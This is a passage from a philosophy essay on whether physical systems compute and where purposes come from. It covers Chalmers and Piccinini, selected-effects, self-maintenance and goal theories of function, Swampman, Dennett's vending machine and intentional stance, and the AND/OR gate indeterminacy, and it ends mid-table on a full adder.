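Chalmers's account gives a good answer to Putnam, at least for computations with many interacting parts. Whether it also answers Searle depends on what we mean by computation. Searle expected that a stricter definition would not help, since people would still have to assign 0s and 1s to the voltages. But Chalmers regards a computation as an abstract specification of causal organisation, so it does not matter to him what anyone calls the voltages or whether they mean anything. We could build a Turing machine from a randomly chosen table that has no sensible interpretation, and it would still be a fact that the machine follows the table. Searle could refuse to call this computation, but a functionalist who thinks causal organisation is enough for a mind does not need to call it that.

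On this account, an object can implement more than one computation. Chalmers says that the machine on his desk implements many at once, from a text editor to a clock program, and that our purposes may decide which we mention. Two further questions are whether some of these descriptions compete with one another and whether steps that a system never takes can affect what it experiences. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a reply to Chalmers, Bishop disputes that such steps can have this effect.

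We also can't tell from a device's causal structure what it is supposed to do. On Chalmers's account, it is an objective fact that the flawed Pentium implemented its own division table and not the correct one, which partly answers Kripke's question about which function a machine computes. But a corrected Pentium implements its table just as objectively, and we can't tell from the causal structure of either chip which table it was supposed to follow.

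Piccinini accepts that a computing system needs more than causal structure. Replying to a reader of *Does Every Physical System Compute?*, he explains that on his mechanistic account it must have a teleological function, or purpose, which he defines as a contribution to a goal of organisms. For the Pentium, the organisms are the people who wanted to divide. A brain contributes to the goals of the animal it belongs to, so its function can be independent of an observer only if the animal's goals are too.

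## The view that nature supplies purposes without a designer

Anyone who thinks that a brain can make mistakes, as the flawed Pentium did, needs a standard that no engineer wrote. Philosophers have looked for one in the history of a species, in the way a living body keeps itself going, and in the goals that organisms pursue. On all three theories, a heart is for pumping even though nobody intended it to pump. Such a theory has to distinguish what a part is for from its other effects, such as the heart's thumping noise. It also has to allow a part to have a purpose it cannot fulfil, because otherwise nothing could malfunction.

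### Selected effects

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function explains why the thing is there. X has the function Z if Z results from X's being there, and X is there because it results in Z. Hearts are there because they pump blood, since animals whose hearts did not pump left no offspring. But the formula also counts things as functions that aren't, and Wright later conceded a counterexample. A man grips an electrified pole, and the current prevents him from letting go. His grip lets the current through, and he is still gripping because it does, so the formula implies that the function of his grip is to conduct electricity.

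Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoid such cases by relying on selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* quotes Neander's 1991 definition of a "proper function". Put simply, an organ's proper function is whatever organs of its type did that helped the animal's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so led natural selection to favour the genes for that organ. Ancestral hearts pumped blood and made a thumping sound, but only the pumping helped, so the heart's proper function is to pump blood.

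Because the function depends on ancestors, an organ can have a function that it cannot perform. If a man's pineal gland cannot secrete the hormone melatonin, its function is still to secrete melatonin. Kripke had complained that "x is malfunctioning" does not specify what x is supposed to be doing. On this theory, a fact about the past determines what x is supposed to be doing.

Not all past selection can determine what a part is for, though. Penguins' ancestors had wings that were selected for flight, but a penguin's flipper is not a broken wing. Several philosophers therefore count only recent selection. An investigator can apply this rule without already knowing what flippers are for, by tracing the line of descent from wing to flipper and dividing it where selection for flight stopped.

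### Self-maintenance

Other philosophers start from what a living body is doing now. Mark Bickhard, and later Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno, tried to explain how a system that keeps itself going comes to have anything it is supposed to do, which Juarrero's chemical cycles left unclear. An organism lasts only as long as it takes in energy and rebuilds itself, and its parts depend on one another. The heart sends oxygen and nutrients to the rest of the body, which in turn keeps the heart alive. Dong and Piccinini explain in *Rethinking Biological Functions* that, on this theory, a part's function is its contribution to maintaining the organisation that maintains the part. The heart's thumping sound contributes nothing, so it is not a function. The standard of failure comes from the organism's own situation, because the organism ceases to exist if all its parts stop contributing.

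A candle flame keeps itself going too, since its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it. Few people would say that a flame has malfunctioned when a draught blows it out. Defenders of the theory can answer that a flame does not build separate parts that do different jobs. This excludes the flame, but they still have to explain why having such parts would mean that a thing is supposed to work in a certain way.

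A stopped heart is a harder case because it no longer helps to maintain anything, so it seems to lose its function just when we want to say it has failed. Dong and Piccinini mention a remedy from the philosopher Brandon Conley (2023), who was defending a different theory. He says that a part malfunctions when it does not play the role that similar parts play in similar systems. This correctly classifies a single stopped heart as malfunctioning, but the standard comes from other animals rather than the failing body. If a disease damaged most of the hearts in a population, the remedy could also fail to count them as faulty, whereas on the selected-effects theory they all would be.

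Some mistakes don't threaten an animal's life. An infant who has repeatedly found a toy in one place may go on reaching there after watching someone hide it in another. Psychologists call this the A-not-B error. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama say the failure lies in a lack of coordination among the infant's own actions and goals. If they are right, an agent's behaviour can set standards of its own beyond staying alive.

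### Contribution to goals

Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini propose a third theory in *The Ontology of Functional Mechanisms*, intended to cover artefacts as well as organs. On their account, a function is a stable contribution to the objective goals of organisms, chiefly survival and inclusive fitness (roughly, success in passing on genes, including through relatives). In more recent work, Piccinini lists the biological goals as survival, development, reproduction and helping others. Dong and Piccinini use "goals" to mean outcomes that organisms spend energy on and that populations must pursue to continue, so a bacterium can have goals without having them in mind.

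The contribution has to be regular to count as a function. Suppose a headache sends someone to the pharmacy, and a bomb destroys her office while she is there. The headache saved her life, but headaches are not for saving people from bombs. A part must also perform its function at an adequate rate when the situation requires it. A heart that beats too slowly to supply the body is malfunctioning, but a gut that slows while its owner runs is not, because the muscles need the blood more urgently.

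The three theories agree about ordinary hearts but differ over stranger cases. Bishop and Nasuto describe one in which researchers grew rat neurons on electrodes and used them to control a small robot. The neurons received signals from the robot's surroundings and sent commands to its motors. Another case is the Pacific salmon, which dies soon after it spawns.

| What is it for? | Selected effects | Self-maintenance | Contribution to goals |
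|---|---|---|---|
| A new mutation that lets a bacterium digest a sugar | Nothing yet | Digesting the sugar | Digesting the sugar |
| A salmon's sperm | Fertilising eggs | Unclear, since spawning does not keep the salmon alive | Fertilising eggs |
| Rat neurons in a robot | What such neurons did for rats | Nothing in the robot, which does not keep them alive | Steering, for the researchers |

Dong and Piccinini treat the mutation as an objection to the selected-effects theory. The objection seems minor, because someone who waits a few generations before calling digestion a function can still say that it helps the bacterium today. The goal theory also has some trouble with new traits. It requires a type of trait to contribute regularly, but on the mutation's first day only one bacterium has it and may have used it only once.

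### A duplicate with no history

In 1976 the philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a population of rabbits coming into existence by accident, and argued that their organs would have functions despite having no history. In Donald Davidson's better-known example from 1987, particles collide by coincidence and form an exact replica of Davidson, called Swampman. Swampman talks like Davidson, and Davidson's family cannot tell the difference. On the selected-effects theory, none of Swampman's organs has a function. If the meaning of a thought depends on functions of this kind, as Millikan and Neander hold, Swampman's thoughts are not about anything.

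Some philosophers accept the conclusion about organs. Garson, in *Putting History Back into Mechanisms*, says that your molecule-for-molecule double would have a heart that pumps blood, but no mechanism for pumping. Fred Dretske tried to make such conclusions easier to believe with a story about his old Toyota Tercel. A storm in a junkyard assembles a copy of the car, but the needle of the copy's fuel gauge doesn't move with the level in the tank. Dretske thinks the gauge hasn't failed to do anything, because nobody designed it to do anything, even though we are tempted to call it broken. This is persuasive for the car but less so for Swampman, who will die if his heart stops, while the car loses nothing when its needle sticks.

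Millikan and Neander also reply that they are describing what functions in fact are, so their theories need not fit our reactions to imaginary cases. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O, and a different liquid that looked just like it would not be water, however many people called it that.

Swampman is more of a problem for someone who thinks that the right computation is enough for consciousness. If a brain computes only when computing is its function, and functions need a history, Swampman's brain computes nothing. He would then lack consciousness even though he is physically identical to a conscious man. Dretske accepted that too, but many philosophers find it incredible. Maley and Piccinini can largely avoid this conclusion, because Swampman's brain would help him survive from his first minute. They still have some difficulty if one of his organs forms with a defect and never works.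 Piccinini's later version, in *Function Drives Structural Development*, defines functions as regular contributions within a population, and Swampman has no population of his own. To call the organ defective, we would have to compare him with human beings, and he isn't related to them.

### Whether survival is a standard

Searle would say that all three theories smuggle in a value, because survival counts as success only for someone who values it.

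Defenders of the selected effects view reply that their norms are descriptive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them with statistical norms and points out that a statement about functions alone doesn't imply anything about what ought to happen. On this view, a doctor who calls a tapeworm's hook defective means only that it can't do what the hooks of the worm's ancestors did that helped them reproduce.

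This answers the charge that the biologist must value survival, but Searle could still ask why a fact about ancestors should count as a standard. Selection can also produce conflicting standards. In a tumour, cells that divide faster leave more descendants, so selection among the cells favours fast division. By that standard, a cell that stops dividing has failed, even though the patient needs it to stop. Neander's definition excludes the tumour's standard because it counts only what helped whole organisms to reproduce. Biologists have good reasons for using that definition, but those reasons concern what they want to explain.

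People therefore seem to choose which of these standards to apply, but not what that standard requires or whether a given organ meets it. This partly answers Kripke, who thought that without a designer nothing could supply a standard. But it does not show that evolution supplies one precise enough to identify a program.

### The frog, the fly and the pellet

A frog will shoot out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. In a pond this is often a fly, but the frog will also snap at a pellet rolled past it. If the detector in the frog's visual system is for detecting flies, its response to the pellet is an error, but if it is for detecting small, dark, moving things, it has worked correctly and the frog has been unlucky.

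The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot determine which of these descriptions is right. Suppose that in the ponds where frogs evolved, flies and only flies were small, dark and moving. A frog that snapped at flies would have snapped at the same things, and got the same number of meals, as a frog that snapped at small, dark, moving things.

The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts always pumped and thumped together, but only the pumping made a difference to survival. Unfortunately, both descriptions of the frog's detector mention something that did make a difference:

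1. The detector responded to something small, dark and moving.
2. The response helped the frog to catch the thing.
3. The thing nourished the frog.
4. The frog survived and had offspring.

Selection favoured the detector because of this whole series, so the problem remains even if some of the moving specks in the pond were not flies.

Neander bases her answer on the first step. Selection can favour a sensitivity only if some animals have it, and no frog's visual system has ever been sensitive to nutritional value. So on her theory the frog's visual signal means something like "small, dark, moving thing", and a pellet does not make it false. The frog can still make mistakes, since one with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs. Millikan bases her answer on the third step. She asks what had to be true for the system that uses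 the signal to do its job. That system catches prey, and it fed ancestral frogs only when there was food in front of them. So on her theory the signal means "frog food", and the pellet makes it false.

David Papineau thinks there may be no exact answer for so simple an animal, and Dennett denies that selection ever yields exact purposes. But the disagreement between Neander and Millikan is partly about which system to judge. When the frog swallows a pellet, its eye has responded as frogs' eyes always have, but its feeding has failed. Similarly, the Pentium matched its circuit design but still got the division wrong. Evolution gives a standard by which the feeding failed, but it is much less clear that it gives a single standard for the eye.

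Multiplication is an even harder case, because nobody's ancestors multiplied numbers as large as Kripke's N, so selection cannot have favoured brains that would multiply such numbers over brains that would nultiply them. Neander's reasoning helps a little, because selection cannot have favoured a special response to numbers above N if no brain has ever had a part that detects them. But all brains fail on long enough numbers, and we cannot tell from evolutionary history whether this failure is a limit on how well they multiply or part of what they are supposed to do.

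People learn multiplication at school, but Millikan can still allow the ability a function, because she thinks that a mechanism can pass on a function to its products. An octopus's skin may form a pattern that no octopus has had before, and the pattern is still for camouflage, because that is what the mechanism producing it is for. Similarly, the ability to multiply could get a function from the brain's capacity for learning, and a neural network might get one from training. But if the brain's capacity is for picking up what teachers teach, then 172 is the wrong answer to thirteen times fourteen by the teachers' standard, so what counts as an error again depends on a kind of observer.

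### Piccinini's computing mechanisms

Piccinini uses functions to explain what a computer is. In *Does Computation Require Representation?* (2015), he first describes mechanisms as systems of organised components that perform functions, then gives an account of the functions of organisms and artefacts, and finally says which mechanisms compute. In the earlier *Computing Mechanisms*, he defines a computing mechanism as one that has the function of producing output strings from input strings, and possibly from its own internal states, by a general rule.

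He now speaks more broadly of "vehicles", the states that the mechanism processes, such as a series of high and low voltages. The rule applies only to differences between parts of the vehicle, whatever the vehicle is made of. One rule in an adder is that two 1s in a column leave a 0 and carry a 1. A machine could follow it with voltages, beads or water levels, as long as it responded differently to the two digits.

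By this standard, most of nature does not compute. A rock does not compute because its parts have no functions. A stomach has a function, but it does not compute because digestion depends on the chemistry of the food. A device whose function was to print random digits would not compute either, because it would not follow a rule. Chalmers, by contrast, accepts that stomachs implement computations.

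The definition doesn't require the vehicles to mean anything, so the puzzle about the frog threatens it less. The frog's eye turns the same patterns of light into the same signals whether the signals mean "fly" or "speck". If the eye computes, a pellet causes no error in the computation.

The mechanistic account also allows for miscomputation, in which a computing mechanism fails to follow the rule it has the function of following. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on physical computation describes a computer that is programmed to compute a function f but malfunctions and produces the wrong output. On a purely causal account, the computer has computed some other function, g, and made no mistake, whereas on Piccinini's account it has failed to compute f, or at least failed to complete the computation correctly.

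*How to Explain Miscomputation* (Tucker 2018) argues that accounts like Piccinini's have trouble describing what a malfunctioning system does compute. Suppose a crack in an adder makes it lose every carry. It then gives 2 for 3 + 1 and 0 for 2 + 2, but still gives 3 for 2 + 1. The adder fails to add, but it follows another rule exactly, and an engineer needs to know that rule to find the crack. Tim Coe needed the same kind of information when he built his simulation of the Pentium. Piccinini could say that a faulty machine has both a rule it follows and a rule it is supposed to follow. He would then need something like Chalmers's causal account to identify the first rule, and functions to identify the second.

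### Makers and users

For artefacts, the second rule still depends on people. In the chapter *Functional Mechanisms*, Piccinini extends goals beyond biological ones to any others that organisms pursue. One function of the Pentium was to divide because people wanted to divide, whether or not this helped them survive. A calculator that formed by chance on a lifeless planet would contribute to nobody's goals, so it would not be a computer. Searle could agree with all this about calculators, since his dispute with Piccinini is over brains.

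One of Kroes's questions for Searle was why a coin that somebody uses to turn a screw isn't a screwdriver. The requirement of regularity provides an answer, because using the coin once is not a regular contribution to anyone's goals. But regularity seems the wrong test for a new invention. The first machine of its kind may burn out as soon as its inventor switches it on, before it or anything like it has contributed to a goal. It has surely malfunctioned, and the obvious reason for saying so is that the inventor intended it to work.

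Philosophers also disagree about design errors. Dewhurst, in *Mechanistic miscomputation*, argues that if a mechanism is in good physical order, a mistake by someone outside it, such as a programmer, cannot make it miscompute. On this view the flawed Pentium did not miscompute, and the fault was Intel's. But on the goal theory a chip gets its function from people outside it, such as customers who want it to divide, so a wrong quotient would seem to count as a miscomputation.

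### From survival to a computation

Brains aren't made for customers, so if a brain has the function of computing, that function must come from the animal's own life or ancestry. But evolution works on physical effects. A neuron helps a frog because it releases a chemical that acts on the next cell, and a different chemical would not work. Computation, however, is not supposed to depend on the material that carries it out. It could follow that neurons are for releasing chemicals and that nothing in nature is for computing.

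Coelho Mollo raises this problem in *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?* (2022) and argues that it disappears when we consider which factors give a computing system its function. In the frog, for example, what mattered may have been that certain patterns of light led to a snap and others did not. Cells made of something else would have helped just as much if they had sent the same signals to the same muscles at the same speed.

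Bishop and Nasuto doubt that evolution can settle what a brain computes. They think living things have standards of their own, because metabolism gives an organism a stake in what happens to it, and they accept that evolutionary history narrows the range of suitable computational descriptions. But natural selection, they write, "does not inscribe a unique computational description into those mechanisms". Somebody still has to decide which physical states to group together, what to treat as input and output, and which physical changes to count as steps. They cite a logic gate that computes AND if we call the high voltage "true", and OR if we call it "false".

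Bishop and Nasuto are right about the names, since a frog catches the same number of flies whichever state a biologist calls 1. But how the frog's body groups those states can affect how many it catches. If a neuron fires when its input passes a threshold, and a muscle contracts only when the neuron fires, the body responds differently to inputs on the two sides of the threshold. If the frog's ancestors ate because of this, selection favoured that division. Bishop and Nasuto could reply that a biologist still chooses to describe the threshold and leave out the smaller changes in voltage on either side of it. She does, but the threshold exists whether or not she describes it.

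### Dewhurst: computing without proper functions

Dewhurst would keep Piccinini's mechanisms and drop the proper functions. He thinks the goal theory may be circular. To know how the heart contributes to survival, we must already know that it works as a pump, but on Piccinini's account we need to know its function to understand the mechanism. He considers the problem worse for computation, because we can see roughly what a heart does by watching it, but we can't see from the outside which computation a brain performs.

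This objection to the goal theory is not decisive. Dewhurst acknowledges that investigators can begin with a rough idea of what an organ does and improve it as they learn more. The theory also concerns what makes it true that the heart is for pumping, and that may be a fact about survival even if physiologists discover the pumping first.

Dewhurst replaces proper functions with the philosopher Carl Craver's view that a part's function depends on what we are trying to explain. The heart is a pump if we want to explain circulation, but a mother's heart is a metronome if we want to explain why her baby's breathing keeps time with its beat. Once we have chosen what to explain, the physical structure limits what we can truthfully say.

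Dewhurst illustrates this with two chips, each of which gives a high output only when both its inputs are high. Chip A responds to 0 volts and 5 volts. Chip B also responds to 2.5 volts, in the same way as it responds to 0. We can call the low inputs "0" and the high ones "1", or the reverse. But we cannot group 2.5 volts with 5 volts when we describe chip B, because the chip responds to them differently. Dewhurst thinks this also rules out Searle's wall, because we would not normally find stable parts in a wall that respond to one another in this way.

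Dewhurst accepts that almost any physical system may compute something from some point of view, so computing cannot be what distinguishes minds from everything else. Coelho Mollo rejects views of this kind in *Against computational perspectivalism*. He distinguishes a part's systemic function, which is its contribution to what the whole mechanism does, from its teleological function, which is what it is supposed to do. Dewhurst's account needs only systemic functions.

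The drawback is that Dewhurst can say much less about failure. In later work he argues that miscomputation is impossible, because a broken computer either computes something else or does not compute at all. An engineer can accept this, since she can still say that a chip does not do what her customers want. A physiologist could explain, step by step, how somebody's brain arrived at 172, but on Dewhurst's view she could not say that the brain had computed anything wrongly.

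## Dennett: purposes are interpretations, including our own

Daniel Dennett accepted the common view that a machine's purposes come from the people who make and use it, but not the accompanying view that people have purposes of their own. Like the defenders of selected effects, he thought that our purposes come from natural selection, but he argued that this makes them derived too, and often inexact.

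### A vending machine in Panama

In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) describes a soft-drink machine with a device for testing coins. A US quarter puts the device into a state he calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Certain metal slugs also put the device into Q, so the machine accepts them too. Accepting a slug is a mistake only because the machine's owners want quarters.

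Now suppose the machine ends up in Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboa coins from the same metal stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines could not tell the two apart if the Panamanian coin dated from between 1966 and 1984. The machine accepts the same objects as before, but different ones now count as errors:

| Object accepted | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|
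| US quarter | correct | error |
| Quarter-balboa | error | correct |
| Slug | error | error |

Nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thinks what matters is whether somebody chose it for its new job. If the local Pepsi franchise-holder picked it because it could detect quarter-balboas, its first acceptance of one is correct, even if it spent the previous ten years detecting quarters. If it reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, though people there may soon find a use for it.

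In 1985 Dennett suggested discussing a machine of this kind, and Jerry Fodor replied that it was irrelevant because Searle was right about artefacts. Philosophers use "intentionality" for the way a thought, sentence or signal is about something. An encyclopedia is about things only because people wrote it for other people to read, so its intentionality is "derived". Fodor and Searle held that human thoughts have "original" intentionality, which they do not get from anyone's use of them.

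Dennett treats people the same way he treats the vending machine. He imagines a planet with animals called schmorses, which only trained biologists can tell from horses. If we take a man named Jones there and show him one, does he wrongly believe he sees a horse, or rightly believe he sees a schmorse? Fodor and Searle think there is a fact about what Jones believes, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks there need be no such fact, any more than there is a hidden fact about what the machine's state Q really means.

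Another of his examples is easier to accept. A tribe uses "glug" for an explosive gas in its marshes, which has always been methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, and they call that glug too. Nothing they have said or done settles whether "glug" means methane or any gas of the wider chemical family that includes both. There is plausibly no answer, since they had never needed to distinguish the two. But this shows only that some meanings are imprecise at the boundary. It would still be a mistake to call a stone glug, and the example does not show that this mistake depends on interpretation.

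Kripke found it bizarre to suppose that a person doesn't know directly whether she means addition. Dennett thinks we have to give up this confidence, because the meaning of our states could change, as it did for the machine, without any change inside us. Jones cannot find out by introspection which animal he is thinking of, though there may still be a fact about it. The philosopher Tyler Burge agrees that what a thought means depends on the thinker's surroundings, but thinks those surroundings give it an exact meaning.

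### The robot and the sleeper

Dennett's main argument for treating people like machines is a story about a robot. You want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to sleep in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for over four hundred years. You could install it in a well-chosen spot, but somebody might build a motorway there, so you put it inside a giant robot that can look for energy and move away from danger.

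Because you will be asleep, the robot has to make its own plans. Other people may have had the same idea, so it also has to compete with their robots for fuel and sometimes form alliances with them. It will set itself further goals, some of them foolish. Another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission and destroy itself. To do all this, the robot will probably need to monitor its own internal states and report on them, much as people do.

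Someone who thinks artefacts have only borrowed purposes must say that the robot only seems to plan and decide, because you built it to keep you alive. Dennett replies that if the robot's purposes are only borrowed, so are ours. Richard Dawkins had described living bodies as "survival machines" for genes. We exist because bodies like ours preserved the genes inside them, and like the robot, we can pursue aims that conflict with our original purpose.

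Dennett admits that the robot had an engineer who wanted something, whereas genes want nothing and natural selection plans nothing. He answers that natural selection can favour a design for a reason that nobody has in mind. For example, a newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest without knowing why. The reason is that those eggs would hatch into rivals for food.

Even so, "borrowed" is a strange word for purposes that nobody had before us. The story works better as a challenge to people who think a designed thing cannot have real purposes. *Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) describes a sceptic of this sort, who believes that a robot's design ties all its actions to its maker's intentions. Such a sceptic has to explain why it matters that an engineer, rather than natural selection, produced the design.

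The story is less effective against Searle, who thinks the important difference is consciousness. He can agree that evolution produced us but add that it produced conscious creatures, whereas the engineer did not. Lynne Rudder Baker made a related argument in 1981. As Berkich explains, she argued that computers cannot act because forming an intention requires a first-person point of view, which no program can supply. Berkich replies that this requirement is too strict even for people. A caveman fleeing a tiger would lose precious seconds if he had to think "I shall climb this tree" before climbing. Whether or not Baker was right, her argument does not depend on who made the computer, so the story of the robot does not answer it.

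Natural selection also differs from an engineer in having no intentions we could ask about. Many animals, from fish to human beings, have visual circuits that respond strongly to patterns with left-right symmetry. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg suggested that this is because, before there were buildings, almost the only things with this symmetry were animals facing the viewer. The circuit could be for detecting predators, or for detecting predators, mates and rivals, or just for detecting symmetry. Philosophers had looked for the right answer to a similar question about the frog and the fly. Dennett thinks that when the evidence supports more than one answer equally well, none of them is the right one.

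### When an interpretation is a good one

Dennett argues that some interpretations predict far better than others, so we can't interpret things however we like. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do, which he calls stances. To predict a chess computer's next move, we could take the physical stance and calculate what its circuits will do. We could take the design stance and assume that the program works as its designers intended. Or we could take the intentional stance, treating the computer as a player who knows the rules and wants to win, and expect it to make the best move. The intentional stance sometimes fails, since the program may play badly, but it saves a great deal of work. In the same way, we expect a man to duck when someone throws a brick at him, without tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from his eye to his muscles.

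To explain why such interpretations are more than convenient fictions, Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses a picture made of 900 black and white dots. The dots form five black bars, but some of them are the wrong colour. We could send the picture to someone by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits, one for each dot. Or we could describe the bars, which takes only a few bits, and then list the exceptions. With the most efficient code, the exceptions take roughly this many bits:

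| Dots of the wrong colour | Bits for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

At 50 per cent noise, mentioning the bars no longer shortens the description, and the pattern has gone. Dennett says that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Beliefs and purposes are real in this sense if attributing them to people lets us predict a great deal with little effort. Astrologers also see patterns in people's lives, but nobody has become rich by betting on those patterns.

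*Dennett and the Intentional Stance*, a textbook chapter, raises an objection involving a Martian scientist who can predict everything we do from physics. The Martian does not need the intentional stance, so we seem to be believers relative to one another but not relative to the Martian. Dennett replies that the Martian would miss patterns that are really there. The picture of the bars supports his reply, because someone could list all 900 dots correctly without ever noticing the bars, and the shorter description would still exist.

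More than one interpretation can be good, however. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones have different theories of what Ella believes and wants. Both predict her behaviour well and attribute their failures to noise. One day Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she will not. Even if Brown is right, Jones may do better on other occasions, and neither may be able to improve his theory by studying his failures. Dennett concludes that there may be no fact about which theory describes her real beliefs. This is hard to accept about someone's intention to die, though he allows that a closer look at her brain might have shown what she would do.

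It is less clear how we could use prediction to work out what the vending machine is for. Whether we call it a quarter detector or a quarter-balboa detector, we expect it to accept the same coins. The two interpretations lead to different predictions only if we also predict what the people around the machine will do. Its Panamanian owner would call an engineer if it began rejecting quarter-balboas, but might not care if it began rejecting US quarters.

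Kripke's machine that fell from the sky has no owner. Dennett discusses a similar case, in which two people agree on everything an artefact will do but interpret it as different Turing machines, and so disagree about which of its actions are errors. He says the question of which Turing machine it really is has no answer. Kripke could agree, but Dennett would say the same about some disagreements over people.

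Even so, his view offers a standard of error for brains that does not need a designer. Someone who says that thirteen times fourteen is 172 will usually correct herself if asked to check. We can predict this if we interpret her as multiplying and occasionally slipping, but not if we interpret her as perfectly computing some odd function that gives 172. Multiplication also has an advantage over Kripke's nultiplication, because describing nultiplication requires mentioning the enormous number N and doesn't improve our predictions. This treats description length as a measure of simplicity, which Kripke said nobody had worked out. But length depends partly on the language, and a sceptic could invent one with a short word for nultiplying.

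### Does a stance need someone to take it?

Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, argue that taking a stance towards something cannot create facts about it. Suppose somebody says that forests are for preventing soil erosion. We could tell a story in which Father Erosion wants to wash the soil away and the Tree Fairy wants to stop him. The story adds no support for the claim, whether or not ecology supports it. They think the same is true of Dennett's talk of "Mother Nature", his name for natural selection.

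Dennett (1993), in *Back from the Drawing Board*, answers that he used this talk to explain his view, not to prove it. As evidence, he points out that biologists justify saying that an eagle's wings are for flying by giving reasons for the wings, though no one ever had those reasons. This is a fair description of biology, but Fodor and Lepore could accept it and still say that the reasons either exist or do not, whatever stance anyone takes. Dennett's own account of patterns commits him to much the same view, except where two interpretations do equally well.

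Fodor and Lepore also argue that if, strictly speaking, we have no beliefs, then beliefs cannot have helped our ancestors to survive. Dennett replies that a sailing boat's centre of gravity is an abstract point, not one of its parts, yet a boat with a low centre of gravity is less likely to capsize. The comparison works well because he claimed that beliefs are not separate objects in the head, not that they are unreal.

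A more worrying objection is that an interpretation seems to need an interpreter. If a brain has purposes only when someone takes the intentional stance towards it, that person must have purposes too, and so needs another interpreter. Searle's question about who uses the brain's computer led to a similar regress. But on Dennett's definition, a pattern can be real before anyone has found it, so no actual interpreter is necessary and the regress does not start. When the philosopher John Haugeland pressed him on whether patterns need someone to recognise them, Dennett said that they need only a possible observer who would respond to them, and that we could count the whole universe as a potential observer.

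A regress also arises if each purpose is borrowed from an earlier one. Dennett ends this regress with natural selection, which gives us purposes without representing any. Fodor (1996), in *Deconstructing Dennett Darwin*, objected that the intentionality of minds is quite different from anything evolution supplies. In *Granny versus mother nature*, Dennett answered that Darwin's theory can explain how meaning arises in small steps from things that have none, just as life arose from things that were not alive. His answer shows that a regress is avoidable, but it does not specify the steps.

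Avoiding the first regress in this way weakens the claim that purposes are interpretations. If a pattern can exist without an interpreter, then the purposes that belong to it are not observer-relative the way money is. The cuckoo had a reason to empty the nest before anybody had thought of that reason. The observer chooses only which of several good interpretations to use and how many errors to accept in return for simplicity.

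Slors (2015), in *Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory*, finds a different circularity in Dennett's account. Dennett says that we can recognise beliefs only by taking the intentional stance, so it doesn't help to explain the stance as treating something as having beliefs. Slors suggests explaining it by describing what people do when they learn to talk about one another's beliefs. He also grounds beliefs in a simpler directedness that does not depend on interpretation, such as that of a frog snapping at a fly.

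The circle concerns how we explain the stance, so it would not show that purposes need an interpreter. There may also be another way out of it. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, argues that people extract real patterns from what they sense when they learn about their surroundings. If so, we might be able to describe how an interpreter finds a pattern without first mentioning her beliefs. Slors's repair would bring Dennett closer to those who think natural selection produces purposes without anyone's interpretation.

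### What happens to the contrast with minds

Searle contrasts a computer, whose symbols and functions depend on its users, with a conscious person, whose thoughts mean what they do regardless of how anyone else interprets them. If Dennett is right, this contrast fails, because a shopping list in your head gets its meaning from its role in a larger set of purposes, just as a list on paper does, and those purposes are open to interpretation too. The fact that a computer's purposes depend on how we interpret it would then prove nothing about whether it has a mind.

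It also wouldn't follow that computers have minds. The intentional stance adds almost nothing to what an engineer can already predict about a vending machine, but we could hardly deal with other people without it. Dennett regards that as a difference of degree, and the robot is much closer to us than the vending machine is. Anyone who wants a sharper division between machines and minds has to base it on something other than observer-relativity, and Searle would base it on consciousness.

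## Does a mechanism perform one computation or several?

The computer on Chalmers's desk implements a text editor and a clock program at the same time, which is unsurprising because the two programs can use different parts of the memory. It is more puzzling when two computations seem to involve the same wires, carrying the same voltages at the same moment. Philosophers use the term "computational indeterminacy" for cases where one mechanism supports a few different computational descriptions equally well. This problem is much narrower than the one raised by Putnam's theorem, on which a rock implements every inputless automaton, but the conditions on implementation that rule out the rock do not rule out indeterminacy.

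### Swapping the names

Bishop and Nasuto take their logic gate from Spencer and colleagues (2013). The gate outputs 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. The last two columns show the same four rows with 5 volts as "true" (T), and then with 0 volts as "true".

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | 5 V is "true" | 0 V is "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | F, F gives F | T, T gives T |
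| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | F, T gives F | T, F gives T |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | T, F gives F | F, T gives T |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | T, T gives T | F, F gives F |

On the first reading the gate computes AND, which is true only if both inputs are true, and on the second it computes OR, which is true if at least one input is. The engineer Ralph Slutz noticed in the 1950s that the same piece of hardware can be both an AND gate and an OR gate. Real gates respond to ranges of voltage (*Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* uses 1–4 volts and 5–9 volts), but the problem is the same.

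Bishop and Nasuto conclude that what any logical system computes depends partly on the mapping an observer uses. The observer can choose which gate to call AND, but not whether a circuit contains two kinds of gate. Suppose one gate in a circuit puts out 5 volts only if both inputs are at 5 volts, and another does so if either input is. If 5 volts stands for 1 and 0 volts for 0, the first gate computes AND and the second computes OR. If we swap the labels throughout the circuit, the two gates exchange names but still differ from each other.

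### An adder that survives the swap

Some devices compute the same function whichever way we label the voltages. A full adder is the part of an adding machine that deals with a single column. It has three inputs, namely the two digits in the column and whatever the column to the right has carried. It has two outputs, the digit to write down and the digit to carry. The outputs depend only on how many inputs are high:

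| Inputs that are high | "Write" wire | "Carry" wire | High is 1 | High is 0 |
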